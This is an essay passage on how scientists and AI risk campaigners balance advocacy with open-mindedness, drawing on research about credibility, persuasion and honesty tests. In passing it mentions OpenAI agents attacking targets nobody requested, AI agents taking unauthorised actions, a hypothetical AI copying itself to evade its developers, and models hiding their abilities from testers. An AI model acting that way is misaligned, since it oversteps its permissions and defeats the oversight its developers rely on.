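In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. distinguishes four roles for scientists. A pure scientist does research without regard to its use, while a science arbiter answers factual questions from people who have decisions to make. An issue advocate argues for a particular policy, and an honest broker sets out the range of policies so that others can choose. If a visitor asks where to eat, the advocate recommends one restaurant, and the broker provides a guide to all the restaurants.

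Pielke thinks a democracy needs people in all of these roles. He objects to what he calls stealth issue advocacy, in which a scientist presses for a policy while claiming only to report the science. By this standard, Elmore's placards are unobjectionable because they are openly advocacy. He also thinks groups with varied views make better honest brokers than individuals, since few people can present every option fairly.

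In *Advocates* (1999), the economists Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole explain how two partisans can gather more information than one neutral investigator for the same money. For example, a minister might have to choose whether to tighten the rules on AI, loosen them or leave them alone. There may be evidence for tightening and separate evidence for loosening, and if both turn up, she will leave the rules alone. She can't see how hard anyone searches, so she can only base their pay on her decision.

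Say that each search costs the investigator 1 unit and finds something 30 percent of the time. If the minister hires one neutral investigator, she has to pay him when the rules change, because he would otherwise have no reason to look. One search gives him a 30 percent chance of being paid. Searching on both sides gives him a chance of

2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42 percent.

The second search raises his chance of earning the bonus by only 12 percentage points, because it may turn up evidence that cancels what he already has. To get him to do it, the minister must offer a bonus of at least 1/0.12 ≈ 8.3 units, so she pays 3.5 on average for work that costs 2. If a search succeeded half the time or more, no bonus would get him to do both.

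Suppose the minister instead hires two advocates and pays each only when their side wins. Each wins 0.3 × 0.7 = 21 percent of the time, so a prize of about 4.8 is enough to make each of them search, and she pays 2 on average for the same two searches. Neither advocate minds damaging the other's case, whereas the neutral investigator was damaging his own. This advantage depends on the minister being unable to pay for the evidence directly. If she could reward each finding as it came in, one investigator would do just as well.

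Some stubbornness can also help a group that isn't paying anyone. In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), the philosopher Kevin Zollman modelled scientists who choose between two methods, see each other's results and switch to whichever looks better. They sometimes abandon the better method after a run of bad luck. If a standard treatment works half the time and a new one works 55 percent of the time, the new one has about a 26 percent chance of curing fewer than half of its first ten patients. If everyone then drops it, nobody finds out that it was better. With a thousand patients that chance falls below 0.1 percent, so it helps if a few researchers are stubborn enough to keep testing it. Zollman found that strong initial opinions could protect a group in this way, but that combining them with poor communication made the disagreement last too long.

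Gabriel and O'Connor (2024) got a similar result in *Can Confirmation Bias Improve Group Learning?* They simulated scientists who tended to ignore evidence that didn't fit their beliefs, and found that a moderate bias often helped the group but a strong one hurt it.

AI policy meets these conditions only in part. Campaigners do have well-funded opponents in AI companies and their investors. But those opponents mostly argue about economic growth and competition with China, and hardly anyone is paid to look for flaws in the argument about extinction. Legislators aren't neutral judges, because they have parties and donors to please. Much of the important evidence is inside the companies, where outside advocates can't look for it.

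The models of stubbornness assume that scientists share their results and can keep getting new ones. Those assumptions are reasonable for research on whether a training method makes AI systems less deceptive, and the field would probably benefit if a few people kept working on unfashionable methods. But the models don't apply to forecasts of extinction, because no series of trials will ever show that a stubborn forecaster was wrong.

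All this favours letting some researchers campaign openly while others stay out of it. Elmore is right that one person can do both jobs, but if everyone who understands AI risk also campaigns about it, legislators have no neutral expert to ask.

### Does campaigning cost scientists their credibility?

Researchers often avoid advocacy because they expect to lose the public's trust. John Kotcher and colleagues tested this in *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (2017). They showed 1,235 Americans a short biography of a fictional climate scientist and one of six Facebook posts by him. Some posts only gave information, and others called for action on climate change, limits on emissions from coal plants or more nuclear power stations. People found him about equally credible after every post except the call for nuclear power, which lowered his credibility. None of the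 posts affected trust in climate scientists generally.

With about 200 people per version, the experiment had a good chance of detecting an effect of roughly 0.28 standard deviations, so it could have missed a smaller loss of trust. It also tested only one post by a stranger, whereas a campaigner posts for years. *Controversy matters* (Beall and colleagues, 2017), a follow-up, tested reactions to scientists who took positions on flu, marijuana, severe weather and climate change. Advocating a solution sometimes raised the scientists' credibility and in one case lowered it.

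Campaigning for a party or candidate seems to put researchers' credibility at more risk than campaigning for a policy. In 2020 the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. Floyd Zhang (2023) later showed the endorsement to some Americans, chosen at random, and Trump supporters who saw it trusted the journal much less and were less willing to read its articles on Covid-19. The endorsement had little effect on people's views of the candidates.

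The public is divided on whether scientists should get involved in policy. Viktoria Cologna and colleagues (2025) surveyed almost 72,000 people in 68 countries, and about half thought scientists should be more involved in policymaking. In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey, 51 percent of Americans wanted scientists to take an active role in policy debates and 48 percent wanted them to stick to establishing facts. About two-thirds of Democrats favoured an active role, compared with about a third of Republicans.

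A researcher who wants a safety standard that most people would accept probably risks little trust by saying so. Calling for a ban on superintelligence may be more like calling for nuclear power, though none of these studies tested that. The studies measured whether people trust a scientist who campaigns, not whether they should. If campaigning biases her a little and her audience trusts her as much as before, they trust her slightly too much.

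### Hiding mistakes from opponents

Climate scientists have faced this problem for much longer. In 1989 the climatologist Stephen Schneider told *Discover* magazine that scientists feel torn between stating all their doubts and offering the simple, frightening scenarios that get media coverage. He hoped they could be both honest and effective.

In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change said in a report that the Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, a claim with no proper scientific source. When an Indian government paper questioned the alarm in 2009, the panel's chairman called the paper "voodoo science". A few weeks later the panel had to express regret for its error.

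Also in 2009, somebody published more than a thousand emails taken from the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia. The unit's director, Phil Jones, had earlier told one sceptic that he saw no reason to hand over data to someone who only wanted to find something wrong with it. The Muir Russell review, which the university commissioned, found no reason to doubt the scientists' rigour and honesty, but criticised a consistent lack of openness. It also judged one of their graphs misleading, because they hadn't explained that they had cut off some tree-ring data and joined on thermometer readings.

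Jones had good reason to expect some of his critics to treat him unfairly. But someone who wants to find errors in a data set is the right person to check it, and refusing him made sound research look suspicious. The physicist Richard Muller, who had criticised climate researchers himself, later reanalysed the world's temperature records with partial funding from a foundation of the industrialist Charles Koch. He confirmed the warming, and his result was more convincing than another paper from Jones would have been.

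An AI safety researcher who finds a mistake in a famous demonstration faces the same temptation to keep quiet, since a company's lobbyists will quote her correction. But they can quote it only for a short time, whereas if they find the mistake first, they can use it to cast doubt on everything else she has written.

### Campaigning from inside a company

In 2026 some of the most prominent campaigners were people who build AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress and gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He still thought the calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators employee-level access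 so they could check safety practices and report incidents, and he committed Anthropic to doing so. He also proposed coordination, first among companies in democratic countries and then among governments worldwide.

Embedded evaluators could provide some of what the minister in Dewatripont and Tirole's model lacks, because they can look for evidence inside the companies and have less reason to favour a side. They would be much less useful if a company could choose friendly ones or stop them from publishing. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI #197* that OpenAI had agreed to at least some form of the idea by early December.

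*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed on 30 November with principles for legislation. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Anthropic had also moved more than 100 employees from improving its models to safety and alignment, and had begun waiting 14 days after training a model before using it to research the next model's capabilities. These steps, like the delay in training Anthropic's next model, are some evidence that Amodei is sincere, but they don't show that he has chosen the right policy.

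Amodei still called a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", and said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. According to Common Dreams, Congressman Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence, responded, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better." Protesters had already planned to gather at Anthropic on 19 November, the day it sold shares to the public, according to *AI #195*, another of Mowshowitz's posts.

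In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects that by racing to build superintelligence, Anthropic pushes its rivals to build it faster. He also says that Amodei has to believe careful engineering can make the risks small, because nothing else would justify the company's strategy. Amodei could have that motive and still be right about the engineering. But he can't be a neutral judge of whether his own company should exist, even if he thinks about it honestly, so other people who know the technology need to answer that question too.

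Warnings became more urgent that month. In *AI #194*, Mowshowitz reports that Kokotajlo's baseline scenario now had AI rapidly improving itself in 2027, and that Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, saw a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months". Mowshowitz expects some people to declare both men discredited if nothing dramatic happens in 2027. He thinks they should lose some credibility, but not much.

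The arithmetic supports him. If one forecaster gives a takeover a 20 percent chance within a year, another gives it 1 percent, and nothing happens, the result favours the second by about 1.24 to 1 (0.99 to 0.80). An observer who had trusted them equally should now give the second about 55 percent of her trust. A campaigner who had left out the probability and told a crowd that AI would take over in 2027 would have been wrong.

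## How can one tell open-minded engagement from advocacy?

A campaigner who takes questions after a talk may want to find out whether she is wrong, or may only want practice at answering objections. Either way, she will probably listen carefully and take notes. The difference is whether a good enough objection would change her mind, which the audience can't see.

### When it is reasonable to be closed-minded

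The philosopher Jeremy Fantl's definition of open-mindedness, in *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018), requires more than hearing an argument out. A person is open-minded toward an argument against her view only if she is willing to become less confident in that view when she has spent time on the argument, finds every step compelling and can't find a flaw.

Fantl thinks people sometimes shouldn't be open-minded in this sense, even about controversial questions. Fantl (2024), in *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind and Replies*, gives the argument in three steps:

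1. A person can know that a controversial claim is true even when she can't fault an argument against it.
2. If she knows something, she should do whatever that fact is a decisive reason to do. Someone who knows that a glass contains petrol, for example, normally shouldn't drink from it.
3. The fact that an argument is misleading is normally a decisive reason not to become more confident of its conclusion.

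Someone who knows that Lee Harvey Oswald acted alone in killing President Kennedy also knows that any argument for a conspiracy is misleading, so she should disregard it even if she can't say what is wrong with it.

The first step depends on the idea that unsurprising evidence is weak, as Gregory Stoutenburg's review of *The Limitations of the Open Mind* explains. An amateur should expect to find no flaw in a clever argument whether or not it has one, so finding none should hardly change her mind. An expert who finds no flaw has more reason to change hers. Suppose she thinks a claim has a 5 percent chance of being true, and she would find no flaw in the argument for it 95 percent of the time if the claim were true but only 10 percent of the time if it were false. Finding no flaw should then raise her estimate to 33 percent.

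Ballantyne (2024), in *Let Me Think About It More*, suggests that open-mindedness might just be a commitment to keep thinking about an argument. Fantl replies that a scholar could spend her life studying Zeno's arguments that nothing moves without ever being prepared to doubt that things move. Fantl's definition is more useful for judging advocates, because Graham, the campaigner who read the critics only to prepare for questions, also kept thinking about their arguments.

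Ballantyne also doubts that amateurs can rely on what feels obvious to them. Fantl thinks this feeling sometimes amounts to knowledge, so an amateur can reject statistical arguments for psychic powers because she finds it obvious that nobody has them. Ballantyne answers that she hasn't trained her sense of the obvious on the relevant evidence, so if she is right, it is by luck. He would dismiss an industry-funded paper denying that smoking causes cancer, because he knows that experts agree that it does and that the paper's writers have a likely source of bias.

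There is no such agreement about AI risk, so hardly anyone can use Fantl's argument on the main question. A believer who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent doesn't claim to know that it will happen. A doubter may claim to know that it won't, but must explain how, when so many AI researchers think it might. Both can know narrower facts, such as that AI agents have taken unauthorised actions on real computer systems, and nobody needs to be open to a clever argument that this is impossible.

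Fantl accepts that people who wrongly think they know something will misuse his principle. He replies that an empty gun is safe to fire even though people can be wrong about whether a gun is empty. That defends the principle, but a motivated reasoner also feels that she knows, so she can't use the principle to find out whether her reasoning is motivated. Stoutenburg suggests that anyone who finds Fantl's conclusion too dogmatic should doubt that we know so many controversial things.

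### Pretending to be open

A closed-minded person can still have good reasons to discuss a subject, such as convincing her opponent or understanding him better. Fantl warns that it is hard to do this without deceiving him or talking down to him. Fantl imagines a friend who has come to believe in the QAnon conspiracy theory and wants to discuss his evidence point by point. A closed-minded listener who nods and calls the evidence promising is lying about her reaction. If she admits that she is there only to change his mind, he will probably lose interest, which Fantl considers rational.

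She could also say nothing about her motives. People often do this, but Fantl thinks this case is worse because she hides her motives so that her friend won't act on them. He compares her to an estate agent who doesn't mention that the sellers of a house are avowed Nazis, because buyers might go elsewhere.

In *Comments on Jeremy Fantl's The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2024), the philosopher Miriam Schleifer McCormick argues that when harmful false beliefs are spreading, we have good reason to engage with at least some of the people who hold them in order to change their minds. Fantl agrees that people can do this honestly, particularly with close friends, but thinks it takes an unusual sort of charm.

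An AI risk advocate who invites an open discussion with no intention of learning from it is misleading her audience, even if everything she says about AI is true. She can avoid this by telling them how open she is. She might say that she has studied the question for years and doesn't expect to change her mind that evening, but would like to hear any objection that is new to her. She may persuade fewer people that way.

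### Opponents who haven't studied the subject

The reader who defended Krueger in 2019 expected to learn little from opponents who had never thought about AI risk. Fantl's argument gives this view only limited support, because it allows a person to disregard an argument when she knows its conclusion is false, no matter how long her opponent has thought about it.

An opponent's opinion is weaker evidence if he hasn't studied the subject. Ballantyne's point about untrained feelings applies to a surgeon who finds it obvious that AI will never be dangerous, and equally to someone who finds doom obvious after one podcast.

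The 2019 reader was right about uninformed opinions, but too quick to assume that the people who hold them have no arguments worth hearing. An engineer who has never read about AI risk may know how long it takes to build a chip factory, which affects how quickly an AI system could expand. The three people who came to Krueger's session exposed a gap in his case by asking for a scenario. An advocate who has heard the same objection many times can still reasonably decline to reopen it, provided she has examined it properly once.

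### Naming what would change one's mind

One test of open-mindedness is to ask someone, before the evidence arrives, what would change her mind and by how much. Ines answered this question at the start of her year of study, and the participants in the adversarial collaboration answered it for events up to 2030.

Scott Alexander gives an example from psychotherapy in *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons*, an essay on his blog Slate Star Codex. A patient believes that everyone hates her. She and her therapist agree that she will ask her boyfriend whether he hates her, and she predicts his answer. The therapist has to be open-minded too. Alexander writes that very occasionally, after weeks of therapy, he realises that everyone really does hate his patient, and he starts helping her with social skills instead.

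If someone promises to change her estimate of AI risk when certain evidence appears, and later does so, that is good evidence that she was open-minded. The promise alone is weaker evidence, because she can name evidence that will almost certainly never appear, such as a mathematical proof that no AI could ever cause harm.

An outsider can at least check whether someone's promise to change their mind fits their other opinions. Suppose a doubter puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 percent and says he would go to 50 percent if an AI system copied itself and evaded its developers for a month. His 1 percent has to include the cases where this happens, so he can't consistently give it more than a 2 percent chance (0.01 / 0.50). If he has said elsewhere that he expects such an escape within five years, at least one of his estimates is wrong. A believer can be inconsistent in the same way. If she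 puts the risk at 90 percent and says a certain safety result would bring her down to 30, she can't consistently give that result more than about a 14 percent chance (0.10 / 0.70).

An honest person can fail this test because her view rests on many small reasons, and losing any one of them would barely change it. She may also have a good excuse for breaking her promise. If a model passes the safety test she named because its developers trained it on the answers, she is right to ignore the result. She can make such excuses easier to judge by saying in advance which ones she would accept.

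### Looking for cruxes together

The Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning techniques, developed a version for two people called double crux. Each person looks for a claim that would change their mind about the main question, and they keep going until they find one that would change both their minds.

Suppose Lena wants to temporarily ban companies from training more powerful models, and Omar doesn't. They discover that Lena would change her mind if outside testers could reliably catch a model that hides its abilities, and Omar would change his if they couldn't. The two can then stop arguing about the ban and look at how well testers have done with models that researchers trained to hide their abilities.

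Each of them has taken a risk by naming the claim in front of an opponent, so this is better evidence of openness than taking questions. But Omar could choose a claim he is sure will be settled in his favor, or switch to a new one whenever a claim is settled against him. He might switch once in good faith, since people are often wrong about why they believe things. By the third time, Lena could reasonably suspect that his view never depended on any of the claims.

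Sometimes no shared crux would settle much, as in the adversarial collaboration, so failing to find one doesn't show that either person is closed-minded.

### Galef's self-checks

In *The Scout Mindset*, Julia Galef suggests five thought experiments for noticing one's own bias:

- In the double standard test, a person asks whether she would judge someone else, such as an opponent, in the same way for the same behaviour.
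- In the outsider test, she imagines what someone who had just arrived in her situation would do.
- In the conformity test, she imagines that everyone else has given up the view she shares with them, and asks whether she would still hold it.
- In the selective sceptic test, she imagines that the evidence supported the other side, and asks how credible she would find it then.
- In the status quo bias test, she imagines that her present situation isn't the current one, and asks whether she would choose it.

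Ines needs the selective sceptic test for the paper that undercuts slide six. The conformity test is useful for anyone whose colleagues all agree about AI, whether they work at a safety nonprofit or at a company that sells AI.

These tests are easy to do, but people do them in private and judge their own answers. Ines may sincerely believe that she would have been just as strict with a paper that supported her view, and be wrong. She could get a more reliable answer by asking a colleague to hide the results of several papers, then judging their methods before she sees which side they support.

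Galef also recommends looking for things a person has actually done, such as telling an opponent that he was right. She asks whether people can name critics they consider reasonable, and audiences can ask a speaker the same question. An AI risk advocate who can't name one thoughtful sceptic, or a sceptic who can't name one thoughtful advocate, probably hasn't looked very hard for one.

### Stating the opponent's case

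The economist Paul Krugman claimed that liberals could explain conservative views but that conservatives couldn't explain liberal ones. Bryan Caplan, a libertarian economist, responded on Econlib (2011) by proposing an "ideological Turing test", named after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a human. Caplan would join five liberal social scientists in a chat room, where liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who wasn't really a liberal. Krugman would do the same among five libertarians.

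Caplan called the ability to state opposing views as well as their supporters do "a genuine symptom of objectivity and wisdom". He also offered to bet that he would fool more voters in a test of this ability than Krugman would. His reason was that economists learn Krugman's views in their training, while Krugman would have to learn libertarianism in his spare time. If so, passing the test may show only what someone had to study. A researcher who worries about AI in a department where nobody else does will learn the sceptics' arguments whether or not she takes them seriously.

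In *The Ideological Turing Test*, Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) tried a written version in Britain. They asked 600 people to give three reasons that someone on each side of a dispute about veganism, Covid vaccines or Brexit might offer. Participants passed if people on the opposing side agreed with the reasons written for that side at least as much as with reasons from its own members. The researchers found high levels of understanding on all three subjects, and those who passed were less likely to rate their opponents as ignorant, immoral or irrational. This is some evidence that passing goes with a fairer attitude, though Brand and colleagues point out that you can't tell what people really believe from how well they mimic a view.

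Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* gives more reason for caution. In 2019, 902 Americans each wrote at least 100 words on why they were a Democrat or a Republican, and about half of them were pretending. Another 746 people did no better than chance at spotting the pretenders. Writers who identified strongly with their own party imitated the other one as well as moderates did. Nobody could ask the writers questions, and chatbots have since made it easy to produce such a statement without understanding it, so passing a written test now shows very little.

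Even if someone could pass as a believer under questioning, that wouldn't prove they were open-minded. *Experimental History* mentions Ron Stallworth, a Black police officer who infiltrated the Ku Klux Klan in 1978 by posing as a white supremacist over the phone. He was so convincing that the local chapter tried to put him in charge, though he obviously wasn't considering its views.

Failing is more informative than passing, but genuine supporters sometimes fail too. Econlib describes a 1972 experiment in which Dawes and colleagues had hawks and doves write statements for each other. Hawks rejected as too extreme 16 of the 40 statements doves wrote for them, but they also rejected 11 of 40 that other hawks had written. Without that comparison, the researchers would have blamed the doves for all 16 rejections. They suggested that people may exaggerate an opponent's position because that makes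 his arguments easier to dismiss.

In the AI debate, failing this test should count against an advocate who says she has considered both sides. Passing shows that she understands the sceptics, but does not necessarily show that she is open to changing her mind, since participants in the adversarial collaboration also understood each other well and hardly changed their views.

### Reporting what hurts one's case

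An advocate can also show openness by publishing results that weaken her argument. The online essay *Deep Honesty* contrasts an optimistic grant application that leaves out the applicant's worries about the project with one that is upfront about its weaknesses, though every statement in both could be true.

Outsiders can most easily check for selective reporting when a researcher has listed her planned experiments beforehand, because they can then look for missing ones. Without a list, she can report a few minor problems and leave out a serious one. Admitting weaknesses can even be a persuasive technique. In a 1999 review of persuasion experiments, the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe found that raising an objection and refuting it tends to persuade people better than ignoring it. An advocate therefore gives better evidence of honesty by admitting that she can't answer a serious objection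 than by raising one she can refute.

Someone can report every result that challenges her view and still be sure that none of them matters. But her audience can then use those results to disagree with her, so her own open-mindedness matters less.

### The onion test

Many speakers have to leave things out, and an audience may want to know whether the omissions are misleading. In *The Onion Test for Personal and Institutional Honesty*, Messinger and Critch propose a test that Critch devised and has used since 2008. A person or organisation passes if each layer of information about them "hides but does not mislead about the information hidden within". People who learn more may be told new things, but the kind of thing they learn shouldn't shock them.

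For example, someone who says she usually keeps her health private passes if she later turns out to have diabetes. She fails if she turns out to be a cocaine dealer who counted her business as private too. Someone who asks to take notes on a conversation fails if he puts them in a group chat where he mocks everything the other person said. He could have passed by also asking to share unfiltered thoughts with some colleagues.

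An organisation that campaigns about AI could tell the public that it is showing its most striking results from many experiments, and say where to find the rest. A visitor who later read the full list wouldn't feel misled, as she would if the organisation had presented those results as typical. A company that advertises its safety tests should likewise say whether it publishes the ones its models fail.

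Messinger and Critch note that the test's result depends on what the audience already expects, so a one-sided placard can pass where the same sentence in a scientific briefing would fail. A reviewer of the essay pointed out that people can still guess wrongly after a warning. For example, someone who says she keeps her finances private may be rich or broke, and a friend who keeps paying for her dinner may be annoyed to learn that she is rich. An organisation could also exploit the test with a disclaimer vague enough to cover everything, such as "we don't share all our work".

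An outsider can apply the test only after seeing an inner layer, perhaps through a former employee or a candid discussion online. Even then, the test measures how a speaker treats her audience rather than how open-minded she is, so a complete dogmatist could pass by telling everyone that she is one.

### Methods that work better for true claims

Alexander's essay offers a way to judge the method of persuasion instead of the person using it. He calls a method symmetric if it works equally well for people who are right and people who are wrong. His examples include violence, emotional rhetoric and engaging documentaries. A health agency can film a moving story about a smoker with lung cancer, and a tobacco company can film one about a man who got cancer from asbestos. He argues that logical debate is asymmetric because, under good conditions, the side that is right can find stronger evidence.

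The conditions he sets for such a debate are strict:

1. Two people with opposing views talk to each other.
2. Both want to be there.
3. They respect each other, and each accepts that the other might change their mind.
4. They have no audience to score points in front of.
5. They agree on the question and stick to it.

A public talk about AI risk fails most of these, as do most podcasts that mock the idea. Alexander admits that this kind of debate is slow and reaches few people. He doesn't object to symmetric methods, since opponents will use them anyway, but he thinks anyone who wins with them has won by luck.

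An argument is symmetric if it would convince just as many people when its conclusion was false, so its success is no evidence for the conclusion. Much persuasion about AI risk may be symmetric. In an online discussion of outreach, one participant agreed that the basic case is easy to grasp, since building something far smarter than people sounds dangerous, but said it is also remarkably easy to convince many people that aliens regularly visit Earth. He suspected that many people come to accept AI risk through symmetric arguments and end up with a poor understanding of the danger, so they may support measures that make it worse. As an example, he cited OpenAI's founders, who at first hoped to protect the world from AI by making it available to everyone.

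His comparison implies that an advocate can't treat her success with audiences as confirmation of the basic case. The case may still be right, because true claims can also be easy to believe.

A single demonstration can be good evidence for one claim and no help in judging another. Palisade's cipher exercise works only if the AI really can solve the cipher, so it is good evidence about what AI can do. But it would work equally well if very capable AI turned out to be safe, so it can't help a participant decide whether AI will kill everyone. Similarly, a sceptic's video of a chatbot failing at simple arithmetic shows a real weakness in that chatbot, but the video would look the same whether or not that chatbot's successors were going to be dangerous.

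In *Asymmetric Weapons Gone Bad* (2019), Alexander later worried that reason doesn't always favour the right side either. Long theoretical arguments are hard to check, and skilled speakers can win debates about them for reasons unrelated to truth. On a question like AI extinction, even a careful debate may favour the true side only slightly.

### What an outsider can check

Saying what would change one's mind, looking for cruxes and doing Galef's thought experiments test how a speaker thinks. Outsiders can't see whether her answers are sincere, but they can check whether her numbers are consistent and watch how she responds when the evidence arrives. The ideological Turing test measures how well she understands the opposing view. Reporting damaging results and passing the onion test concern her conduct, which anyone with access to the records can check.

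A speaker can treat her audience fairly even if her mind is closed. She might publish all her data and tell her audience that nothing will change her view. Another speaker might change her mind readily but show only her most frightening slide because she has ten minutes. An audience deciding whether to trust a talk should care most about the speaker's conduct, because it affects the evidence they receive. Her openness matters more to someone deciding whether to rely on her judgment or whether it is worth arguing with her.

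The table shows how Krueger's 2019 post and Palisade's sessions with paid participants do on the tests an outsider can use. "Not shown" means the public record doesn't settle the question.

| Test | Krueger's post | Palisade's sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Named what would change their own minds | Not shown | Not shown |
| Looked for cruxes on both sides | Invited objections; his own cruxes not shown | Looked for participants' cruxes; the staff's own not shown |
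| Stated the opposing case in terms opponents would accept | Probably not, since he listed misunderstandings and no good objections | Not shown |
| Reported what hurt their case | Yes: his main claim didn't convince the attendees, and he lacked a concrete scenario | Partly: staff described a demonstration that failed; how many participants stayed unconvinced not shown |
| Didn't mislead about what they left out | Told forum readers that he rarely mentioned his own risk estimates; what he told researchers not shown | What staff told participants about their aims not shown |
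| Used a method that works better for true claims | Partly: he planned a short talk followed by open discussion | Yes for what AI can do; not shown for whether it will cause a catastrophe |
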